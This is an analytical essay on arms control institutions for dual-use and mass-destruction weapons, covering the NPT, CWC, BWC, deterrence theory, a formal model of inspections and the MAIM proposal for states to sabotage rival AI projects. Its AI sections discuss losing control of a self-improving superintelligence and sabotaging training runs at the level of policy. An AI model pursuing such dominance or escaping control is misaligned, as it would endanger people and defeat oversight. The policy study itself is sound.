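# Arms control and security institutions for dual-use and mass-destruction technologies

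## Which institutions control dangerous technology and what they rely on

Arms control means agreeing to limit the possession, spread or use of weapons. States have bargained over such limits for centuries, but most of today's treaties and inspectorates date from after 1945, and many were developed in response to the atomic bomb. Similar rules now cover chemistry, biology and missiles. Diplomats are arguing over military robots, and a growing number of scholars want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that borrow from the nuclear ones.

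Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. A uranium enrichment plant, for example, raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235 to roughly 3 to 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for a bomb, and the same centrifuges can do both. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water, but armies have also used it to choke soldiers. Between October 2006 and July 2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq intercepted lorries carrying chlorine to water-treatment works and blew them up in a series of suicide attacks, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, published by EUISS, the European Union's security think tank. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small quadcopter that photographs crops can drop a grenade. If such a robot, once activated, selects and attacks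 targets without further human action, it is an autonomous weapon.

The term "weapons of mass destruction" classifies weapons by their effect. In 1948 a United Nations commission applied it to atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive power, according to *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). These weapons overlap only partly with dual-use technologies. A finished nuclear warhead has no civilian use, though the plant that enriched its uranium may well have one. An armed quadcopter is made mostly of civilian parts but falls far short of the 1948 definition, though a great many launched at once might meet it. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction therefore have to deal with both the weapons and the ordinary-looking industry behind them, and most of the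 difficulty comes from the industry.

### The main institutions

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Of its 191 parties, five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states, and the other 186 have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the 186 keep a right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five accept a goal of disarmament. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* describes this as their only binding commitment to disarmament in a multilateral treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, is not a party to the treaty, but the treaty gives it the job of inspecting the 186 to check that none diverts nuclear material to weapons.

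The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright and obliges its parties to destroy any they have. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

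The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It has 189 parties and no inspectorate. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, which has four posts, handles its administration, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers arms that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It had 128 parties in March 2025, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The convention is a framework to which states attach protocols. The five so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions. Autonomous weapons have been on its agenda for years, but in November 2026 US and Russian opposition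 kept the parties from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Exporting states use informal supplier groups to agree on which goods to restrict. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use items. None of these groups is based on a treaty, and each member government enforces the group's common list through its own export licences.

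### Four instruments

The classic way to control nuclear weapons is to restrict their inputs. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Neither occurs naturally in usable form, and the plants that make them are large, costly and few. An input that a weapon requires and few suppliers make is called a chokepoint. Preventing weapons by restricting access to a chokepoint is called control by scarcity, or denial.

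Exporters can attach conditions to a sale instead of refusing it. Four of the five treaties that set up regional nuclear-weapon-free zones allow their parties to supply nuclear material or equipment only if the buyer accepts IAEA inspection (IAEA, *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its parties from trading the more dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside it. For AI, the proposed point of control is the advanced chip. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons, and several of them treat the supply chain for these chips as the counterpart of fissile material.

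Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a punishment that outweighs the gain. Put crudely, it works when *p* × *C* > *G*, where *G* is what the attacker expects to gain, *C* is the harm the threatened punishment would do to the attacker, and *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the victim will identify them and carry out the threat. Even a terrible punishment does not deter if *p* is close to zero, which is why anonymous attacks worry people who otherwise trust deterrence.

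None of the institutions above keeps a force for retaliation, which is left to national armies. But treaties can support deterrence, sometimes by design, so it is a mistake to treat arms control and deterrence as alternatives. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes three aims of negotiators. Disarmament cuts weapons and weakens the interest groups that promote them. Stability means limiting the weapons that reward whoever strikes first. Advantage means restraining a dangerous rival more than oneself. An agreement made for stability deliberately preserves the threat of retaliation. If each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike, neither has much reason to attack, so negotiators restrict missile defences and fast, accurate missiles that would upset the balance. The essay's main case is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic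 Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose American backers had all three aims.

A ban or limit needs verification, which means collecting and judging evidence about whether each party is keeping the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their relevant sites and stocks, inspectors visit to check the declarations, and independent laboratories analyse samples. Any party may also demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none ever has.

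Dual use makes compliance hard to judge because an inspector has to infer what someone intends to do with an ordinary substance. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon, not just those on a list, unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but counts as a chemical weapon when it is put in an artillery shell. The ban on biological weapons uses a similar test. According to a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, it covers agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification.

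A technology's distinguishability is how easily anyone can tell its military use from its civilian use. Scholars separate this from integration, which is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use the technology. The transparency–security trade-off is that monitoring strong enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack the monitored state, for instance by showing where it keeps its missiles.

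Sharing information is the least demanding commitment for governments. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and data exchanges, inform a rival without limiting arms. In 1986, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual reports, which now cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, past weapons work and vaccine plants, among other things. As of September 2025, the highest number of reports submitted in one year was 113, out of 189 parties, and no inspectors check them. Such measures reflect the idea of cooperative security, in which states seek safety by working with rivals through openness and mutual restraint.

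States also share dual-use technology, which is in tension with efforts to restrict access to it. The NPT supports the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear know-how, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* notes, and the Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar promise. Opponents of export restrictions on centrifuges or fermenters often cite these promises.

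| Institution | Restricting inputs | Threatening retaliation | Ban or limit, with verification | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT and IAEA | Yes: conditions on nuclear transfers | No, though five parties keep nuclear arsenals | Yes: 186 parties renounce the bomb, and the IAEA inspects them | Yes: declarations to the IAEA, exchange of civilian technology |
| Chemical Weapons Convention and OPCW | In part: limits on trade with non-parties | No | Yes: total ban with inspections | Yes: declarations to the OPCW |
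| Biological Weapons Convention | In part: parties may not help anyone acquire the weapons | No | Total ban, no inspections | Yes: yearly reports |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Very little: some bans on transferring mines and blinding lasers | No | Bans and limits on use, no inspectorate | Some: meetings and expert talks |
| Supplier groups | Yes: this is their whole purpose | No | No | Yes, among members: for example, notices of refused licences |

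### Two meanings of scarcity

Arguments on this subject often confuse two claims about scarcity. Control by scarcity is the claim that keeping an input such as enriched uranium rare keeps bombs rare. Rivalry over scarce goods is the claim that states arm and fight because land, energy or wealth is limited. *The Purposes of Arms Control* mentions a related explanation of war, power-transition theory, in which rising powers try to revise the distribution of goods in their favour and the leading power tries to stop them.

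Either claim can be true without the other. If a cheap new source of power ended all competition over energy, highly enriched uranium would still be as hard to make, and denial would work as well as before. If anyone could make a dangerous pathogen at home, denial would fail for that weapon, but land would be as scarce as before. Critics who object that security policy rests on scarcity therefore have to specify which claim they dispute.

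Withholding an input makes it scarce for those left out, who may resent the controls. Hatz reports the objection that a club of advanced states controlling AI hardware could deepen global inequality, which is also an old complaint against the nuclear order. The same review recalls the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Controls on advanced chips could meet similar resistance, since the chips are both a chokepoint for a weapon and a source of wealth that every large economy wants.

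### Three tests, and the evidence for them

One can check whether denial and deterrence suit a technology by asking whether it has a chokepoint, whether anyone can identify and threaten an attacker, and whether outsiders can see the military use.

A single verdict on "dual-use technology" is unlikely to hold up, because technologies differ in whether their supply can be controlled, whether attackers can be deterred and whether they can be identified. Enriched uranium has a chokepoint, but chlorine has no real one because industry uses it all over the world. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out that chlorine is not even on the chemical convention's schedules of controlled substances. The men who drove the lorries in the chlorine attacks in Iraq meant to die, which left little to threaten them with. Investigators can sometimes identify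 a chemical attacker, as the OPCW did when it named the Syrian armed forces as the perpetrator of several attacks it documented. Biological weapons look harder to deal with in all three respects, since the BWC Implementation Support Unit judges them easier to develop, transfer and conceal than other weapons of mass destruction. Hatz cites critics of the nuclear analogy who make similar points about AI, which is digital, hard to detect and used across the whole economy.

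The evidence on these tests varies considerably in kind and strength. Argument and formal theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions, such as that a state afraid of being spied on will refuse inspection, but not how often real states are in that position.

Comparisons across many weapons and treaties can find patterns, but there are few cases and the results depend heavily on who picks them. In *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, examined 10 treaties, and placed both dual-use areas and verification regimes among the fields of mixed success. The criteria for choosing the treaties included ratifications, compliance and reduction of harm, which probably tilts the sample towards treaties that worked. The study offers less evidence about talks that collapsed.

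An institution's record shows what its inspectors did and found, but not what states would have done without it. Disarmament talks between the world wars did not prevent the second, and the long peace of the Cold War coincided with enormous arsenals. This seems to count against disarmament, though its defenders reply that the interwar talks never went far enough. Judgments also depend on which part of the record one reads, because inspections can continue while diplomats fail to agree. In May 2026 the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time running, a result its president called "disastrous" (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Yet in 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened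 across 190 states in 2024*.

Observers of robots in war can see how the machines perform under fire, which no laboratory can reproduce. But armies decide what outsiders get to see, and outsiders can seldom tell from wreckage whether a person or a program chose the target. In experiments, researchers can isolate the effect of a threat, or of access to know-how, by randomly assigning people to conditions. But the volunteers are not heads of government in a real crisis, and a novice who completes one laboratory task is still far from having a weapon. Technical tests can establish that a monitoring device detects and hides what it should on the test bench, but not whether a rival government would allow it into its facilities, which is a political decision.

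## Arguments that scarcity and deterrence are the wrong basis, and the replies

People objected to managing the bomb by secrecy and threat almost as soon as it existed. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to urge an American effort to match Germany's. In May 1946 he became chair of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists and telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to warn that the unleashed atom "has changed everything save our modes of thinking". Open Culture's *Albert Einstein Appears in Remarkably Colorized Video* (2023) includes the *New York Times* report of the appeal.

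Einstein wanted to replace the idea that each state should keep its own armaments. In January 1946 he said that preventing war was virtually impossible while sovereign states did so, and that only a world government could bring peace, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. In a fundraising letter a year later, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) gave the reason: "there is no secret and there is no defense". The United States could not keep bombs rare by keeping quiet, because other countries' physicists would work out how to build them.

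A US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal set out a plan in its *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The committee judged that inspection alone could not police the race between rivals that would follow if every country could run its own plants for making bomb material. It proposed to remove the rivalry by having an international Atomic Development Authority take over the "intrinsically dangerous" activities. Neither governments nor citizens would keep a legal right to carry them out, but other nuclear research would stay as free as possible.

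Common ownership would have made dual use much easier to handle. An inspector who found a national plant for making bomb material would not have had to guess the owner's intent, because running the plant would itself have been a breach. The plan still relied on scarcity, since fissile material would have stayed rare but had a common owner. The Soviet Union vetoed the version that went to the United Nations, the Baruch Plan, so nobody knows whether common ownership would have worked.

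By 1982 the two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads, and the argument had moved from who should own such weapons to how their owners should restrain themselves. In *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982), the former Swedish prime minister told the UN General Assembly the findings of a commission whose members came from NATO, the Warsaw Pact, neutral states and the developing world. They agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war or keep one limited. They also agreed that no number of weapons would protect a country from attack, so its security depended on its enemy's restraint. They wanted to replace deterrence through armaments with "common security", which is the best-known version of cooperative security. In practice it meant accepting parity instead of seeking superiority, and continuing to negotiate however badly the other side behaved. The commission also proposed a test ban,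 a chemical weapons ban, and sending UN forces to border disputes before fighting started.

In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney sorts nuclear thinkers into three schools. The repair school treats the bomb as one more weapon for states to manage through better strategy. Reformers rely on deterrence and use arms control to make it more stable. Revolutionists hold that the state system has to change. Deudney describes how their case has grown since the 1980s. Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, so a large attack might destroy the attacker even if nobody fired back. Historians have found that the Cuban missile crisis came closer to nuclear war than people had thought. Weapons could also leak to cults or criminal gangs.

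The soot finding can also support the reformers. In terms of the rule *p* × *C* > *G*, it adds a harm that the attacker would suffer after a large attack even if the victim could not identify anyone or did not dare to respond. This gives an attacker who believes the science more reason to hold back, but it does not protect against accidents or against anyone who does not believe the science or does not care.

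In a contribution to the series The World Transformed, Paul Fernhout opens by adapting Einstein's line to criticize people for using "tools of abundance to create weapons to compete over perceived scarcity". Fernhout says they build nuclear missiles to fight over oilfields when they could build power stations, engineer plagues to fight over farmland when biotechnology could grow enough food for everyone, and build military robots to force people to work when factory robots could do the work. Fernhout compares them to two thirsty people trying to drown each other in a Great Lake.

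The case for change therefore contains four separate claims:

- States arm and fight mainly because land, energy or wealth is limited.
- Technology could make these things abundant, and most of the reasons for war would then go.
- Deterrence is too unreliable to depend on.
- Because every state is now vulnerable, rivals have good reason to cooperate, and can.

Only Fernhout needs the claims about scarcity and abundance. Einstein, the Palme commission and the revolutionists could lose both and keep their argument.

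### Would abundance end the fighting?

Scarcity causes some wars, but it is a poor general explanation. Palme counted 130 to 140 local wars since 1945 and attributed conflicts in the developing world to territorial claims left over from colonial rule, ethnic and religious hostility, and struggles for political influence. Palme treated poverty and the unequal distribution of wealth as strains that might lead to violence.

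The evidence is against the simple version of the scarcity theory even for oil, which should be its easiest case. Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that states very rarely fight major wars to seize oil, because conquering and running foreign oilfields costs so much. Jeff Colgan finds in *Petro-Aggression* (2013) that oil does contribute to war, but largely through abundance rather than scarcity. He argues that oil income makes revolutionary governments more aggressive because it pays for their military ventures and protects them from opposition at home.

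A shortage of land or energy can hardly explain Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 either. Russia is the largest country in the world and one of the biggest exporters of oil and gas.

Fernhout's partial answer is that the scarcity is "perceived", because people keep fearing shortage out of cultural inertia after it has ended. That may be true, but it weakens the case for abundance as a cure. If the fear persists amid plenty, more plenty will not remove it, and the remedy has to change people's minds. Fernhout accepts this, and values local 3D printers and a basic income of $2,000 a month mainly for their effect on how people think.

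Other motives for war have nothing to do with shortage. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned weapons, cites the three causes of war that Thucydides attributed to Athenian envoys at Sparta: fear, honour and interest. Abundance mostly addresses interest. It might leave fear untouched, since a rich neighbour can afford a bigger army. Technology also can't satisfy every state's desire for honour, because only one state can be the most powerful.

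Sceptics at the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, go further. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) includes the belief that a liberal economic order brings peace in her list of fallacies. After the Cold War, Western governments expected trade to make China and Russia more liberal and less warlike, but China used much of its new wealth to arm. This example shows that wealth does not guarantee peace, but not that wealth generally leads to arming. Japan and West Germany also grew rich after 1945 without building nuclear weapons, though both had American protection.

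Advanced AI may be the hardest case for the abundance argument. It could do much of the world's work, which is about as close to Fernhout's hope as any technology has come. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect it to bring rival powers to the edge of conflict, because a state with much better AI than everyone else might be able to dominate them. Such states would be competing for relative power, which abundance cannot increase for everyone.

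### What deterrence needs

A threat of punishment works only under certain conditions. The victim must be able to work out who attacked, which is called attribution. The attacker must have something it would hate to lose that can be targeted in retaliation, and it must value survival more than the aim of the attack. Leaders also need enough time to find out what is happening and choose a response. In the rule, *p* falls if attribution or time is lacking, and *C* falls if there is no target or the attacker is ready to die.

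| Threat | Attribution | Target for retaliation | Attacker values survival | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed state | Usually good: sensors track missile launches | Yes: cities, forces, government | Usually | Less than an hour under missile attack; longer if some weapons can survive it |
| Pathogen released by a small group | Poor: an attack may look like a natural outbreak | Few or none | Often doubtful | Plenty for retaliation, but the disease is already spreading |
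| Swarm of cheap drones | Good in open war, poor in a covert raid | Yes, if a state sent it | Depends on the sender | Minutes to defend, longer to retaliate |
| AI project aiming at dominance | Rivals must find the project before it succeeds | Yes: datacentres, chips, power supply | Yes, but the prize may seem worth the risk | Disputed: estimates run from days to years |

Nuclear-armed states fit the conditions for deterrence best, since strategists developed the theory with them in mind. Even for these states, deterrence influences only decisions and cannot prevent warning-system faults or warhead accidents. Deudney cites both as reasons the risk is higher than people used to think.

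Deterrence is least suited to a small group with a pathogen. The anthrax letters of 2001 show how slow attribution can be, even when the attacker uses the post and the victim is the United States. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect, who worked at an American army laboratory. Members of such a group may also be ready to die, like the chlorine bombers in Iraq, and they have no territory to threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly support deterrence in other cases but do not propose it here. They think bioterrorism gives the attacker a strong advantage, and they rely instead on denial, by keeping chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists and encouraging AI companies to build in safeguards that detect and prevent malicious use.

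Drones are harder to classify because whether threats can deter their use depends largely on who sends them. If a state launches a swarm across a border, its rival can threaten retaliation as it would for other attacks. But a covert team could launch the same drones from a lorry near the target, and their commercial parts might give little evidence of who bought them. Drones are also cheap enough to use in small raids. A victim may not think such a raid worth a war, and an attacker who expects this will discount the threat. Defence is probably a sounder basis than punishment for dealing with this kind of attack, because it can make the raid fail even if the victim cannot identify the sender.

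### Deterrence by sabotage between AI powers

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring countries from building an AI that would let one of them dominate the rest. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

They most fear what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement. It might produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. If the state running the project lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate its rivals. Either way, rivals would have reason to stop the project, and each state, knowing this, would have reason not to start one.

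The threat escalates in steps, starting with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run, modelled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges. After that come open cyberattacks on datacentres or power plants, then physical strikes on them, and finally wider hostilities. According to the proposal, a determined state could not protect itself at a bearable cost. Putting a large datacentre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

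To keep the arrangement stable, each side should make its escalation ladder clear in advance, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Under the proposal, states would also agree not to fortify their datacentres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

Critics soon pointed out that MAIM bears little resemblance to MAD. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could reliably attribute attacks or retaliate for them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because the saboteur acts before the dangerous AI exists. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This answers part of the objection, since a state threatening sabotage has to find a project, not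 trace an anonymous attack. But a state whose training run is sabotaged will want to know who did it, and may retaliate against the wrong country.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised what looks like the most serious problem. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or its rivals sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason not to try.

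Suppose a government must spend *K* on its project, values dominance at *V*, and expects rivals to wreck the project with probability *s*. If it stops now, it gains and loses nothing. If it carries on, it can expect (1 − *s*)*V* − *K*. If *V* is 100 times *K*, carrying on is worthwhile unless *s* is above 99 per cent. Rivals can lower that threshold by adding a further punishment, *H*, when they wreck the project, which makes the expected result (1 − *s*)*V* − *K* − *sH*. If *H* is as large as *V*, the threat deters the government once *s* passes about 50 per cent.

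Hendrycks and Khoja reply partly in this way. They expect rivals to climb the escalation ladder, and they doubt that any state would continue its project if they did. They also say the threat can be useful even when it fails to stop a project, because it makes the project's owner spend money on protection and may steer it away from the riskiest methods. But the extra punishment has to come from the upper steps of the ladder, such as strikes on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Against a nuclear-armed state, those steps could start the war that the scheme is meant to prevent, so the target may not believe the threat. The forum post *The Jackpot Jinx* makes a related objection, that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that under any pair of plans at least one side could do better by changing its own plan alone. On the algebra above, holding back is stable only if sabotage is very likely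 to succeed or the added punishment is both huge and believable.

Timing and visibility are also in dispute. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. They also defend some vagueness about where the line lies, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested it. The analogy is not very close, because everyone can see when a power grid has failed, whereas a recursion happens inside a datacentre, on chips that can also serve ordinary customers. AI already helps with AI research, so the line between assisted and fully autonomous work is a matter of degree. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium backed by airstrikes,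 which assumed that states could watch for a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints apply to any race to superintelligence, and that rivals would be tempted to strike early with or without a doctrine. This is probably right, and it is the best argument for telling rivals in advance what would provoke an attack. But it also means that MAIM describes a danger as much as it solves one. Its proponents concede that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement, so the scheme needs some of the cooperation between rivals that deterrence was supposed to replace.

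### Gray's argument that arms control fails when it matters

The strategist Colin Gray thought such cooperation was a false hope. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible" (quoted in Deudney). On this view, states arm because their political aims conflict. A weapons treaty doesn't change those aims, so a hostile government will sign only if the limits barely constrain it or hurt its rival more, and it may cheat afterwards. Friendly governments could easily agree on limits but have no use for them. Trachtenberg observes in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that the United States needs no arms treaty with Britain or France.

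Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official now at NIPP, applies this to the present. He argues that American negotiators want stability, meaning the existing order, while Russia and China are building up their forces to change that order. From this point of view, common security looks naive because Palme's commission assumed that enemies who could destroy each other would put survival first. A government may want to survive and still think it can gain by taking more risks than its rival.

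Dodge gives the history, from the naval treaties of the 1920s to the present. One of her cases is the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American officials expected that if neither side built defences, neither would need more missiles, but the Soviet Union then greatly expanded its strategic arsenal. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and, instead of entering a new arms race, agreed with Russia to cut offensive forces.

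The case weakens the belief that restraint is always returned, but it is weaker evidence that the treaty did harm. The offensive agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries then put several warheads on each missile, which the United States had begun doing first. By 2002 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Dodge also measures success mainly by advantage to the United States, and her cases illustrate the fallacies she identifies, so they cannot show how often treaties fail.

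Enemies do sometimes agree, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did when they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. This was less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and all three were worried about fallout. Gray's followers could answer that the treaty only moved testing underground, and that Trachtenberg denies only that "meaningful" arms control is possible. But if a treaty between enemies never counts as meaningful, no evidence could count against the theory. It is easier to defend a more modest version, in which hostile states can agree where their fears overlap but will seldom give up a weapon that their main political aims depend on.

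The two camps also explain the end of the Cold War differently. Keith Payne, in the foreword to Dodge's study, says that hostility eased first and treaties followed. Deudney treats arms control as part of what brought the rivals together, and blames its later collapse on states that stopped maintaining it. The easing of hostility and the progress of arms control overlapped for several years, so this case alone cannot show which caused the other.

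The sceptics still support talking to adversaries. Trachtenberg favours regular communication with Moscow and Beijing, provided nobody expects it to become a negotiation, and warns that it may only reveal how far apart the parties are. Dodge would let negotiations continue, with a designated "red team" to challenge the American side's assumptions. Hostility cannot fully explain why agreements fail, because some bitter enemies have signed them and others, no more hostile, have not. Part of the difference may be how much an inspector would have to see, which formal models of arms agreements try to capture.

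## A model of why states rarely agree to limit arms

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this as puzzling as war, because two rivals that arm against each other could have agreed to the same balance of power and kept the money. Even enemies like to save money, so Gray's explanation, that their political aims conflict, is not enough. A state that is keeping its word can prove it by admitting inspectors, and if inspectors would catch any cheating at once, neither side has to trust the other. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, therefore leaves open why states so often refuse to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman set out to explain this refusal.

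In the model, two states bargain over disputed issues. State B may arm, and state A may monitor B and respond. In each period, A either offers B a share of what is in dispute or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects any offer, and then secretly chooses whether to invest in arms. The investment may fail. If it succeeds, A learns of it at once, because B gains nothing from strength that A doesn't know about, and A must offer B more from then on.

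Without a deal, B keeps inspectors out and tries to arm. A then either tolerates this or fights, and both choices waste resources. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A gives B better terms than it would otherwise get. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

### When a deal can do without inspections

A can always use its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman show that these are enough to support a deal if, and only if:

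δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The values in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a benefit next period is worth today, as a share of its full value | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment gives B the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | Varies |
| k | Cost to B of one period's investment | 0.2 |
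| W | What B can expect in the long run once it has the weapon | 13 |
| V | What B can expect in the long run if the deal collapses | 3 |
| S | What the two states together save by keeping the deal | 2 |

When δ is 0.95, everything in dispute, now and in the future, is worth 20. If the deal collapses into conflict, A gets 15 and B gets 3. The conflict destroys the remaining 2, so *S* is 2.

The right side of the condition is B's temptation to cheat. B invests *k* for a chance λ of moving from *V* to *W*, a gain of 10 in the example. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating. A can reward B's restraint with at most *S*, since A would rather drop the deal than give more. B loses that reward if its investment succeeds, because everyone then knows B cheated, or if the investment fails and A detects it.

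In the example, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 − 0.2, or 0.75. If A detects only 5 per cent of attempts, the left side is 0.28, so B would cheat and the deal fails. If A detects 40 per cent, the left side is 0.87 and the deal holds. The deal needs a detection rate of about 33 per cent, so it can hold even if A misses nearly two attempts in three.

A has to watch more closely when B could arm faster or gain more from arming. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else is supposed to have any. Dual use makes monitoring harder by lowering τ. Malicious code, for example, is harder to tell from other code than a battleship is from a liner.

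If the weapon is easier to get, so that λ is 0.3, and *S* stays at 2, the temptation rises to 2.65. Even if A is certain to detect every attempt, the left side reaches only 1.9. No amount of monitoring can sustain the deal, because A can respond only after the period ends, and by then B has had one attempt with a 30 per cent chance of success.

This second case violates Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, which keeps λ small and lets A react before B gets far. The assumption is reasonable for battleships, which take years to build, but doubtful for a weapon that a state could assemble in weeks from civilian parts. The example therefore shows why easily acquired weapons are hard to limit, apart from any difficulty in observing them.

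### What else the inspectors see

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. The first condition still applies, with the higher τ and with one change: A may now punish cheating by attacking while B is exposed. Inspectors at a military base may also learn how to attack it, so a deal with inspections has to meet a second condition as well. Let *X* be what A could get by turning on B with the inspectors' information in hand. The condition can then be written:

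X + λW + (1 − λ)V − k/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the value of everything in dispute, which is 20 in the example. The deal has to give A at least *X*, or A will exploit B's openness. It also has to give B at least what B could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, which is the rest of the left side and comes to about 3.8. The two amounts add up to 20 or less only if *X* is no more than about 16.2. A could expect 15 from a conflict without inspections, so a deal is possible only if the inspectors' information raises that by no more than about 1.2.

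These two conditions formalize the transparency–security trade-off. The first sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum, and no deal works if the minimum is above the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether B was arming, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that under their assumptions the two states would always reach a deal. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and inspect each other, and find that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent an agreement.

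How much a state reveals by admitting inspectors depends partly on the weapon. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants that work slowly, but to check a ban on turning freely available material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing. It also depends on the country. A state with a free press and privately owned factories reveals little, since much of what inspectors could learn is already public.

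### Iraq and its inspectors, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and made the lifting of sanctions depend on cooperation with inspectors. Iraq secretly destroyed its stocks, along with many of the records that could have proved it had done so. It then obstructed the inspectors on and off for years. In 2003 the United States invaded to end Iraq's weapons programmes, which no longer existed.

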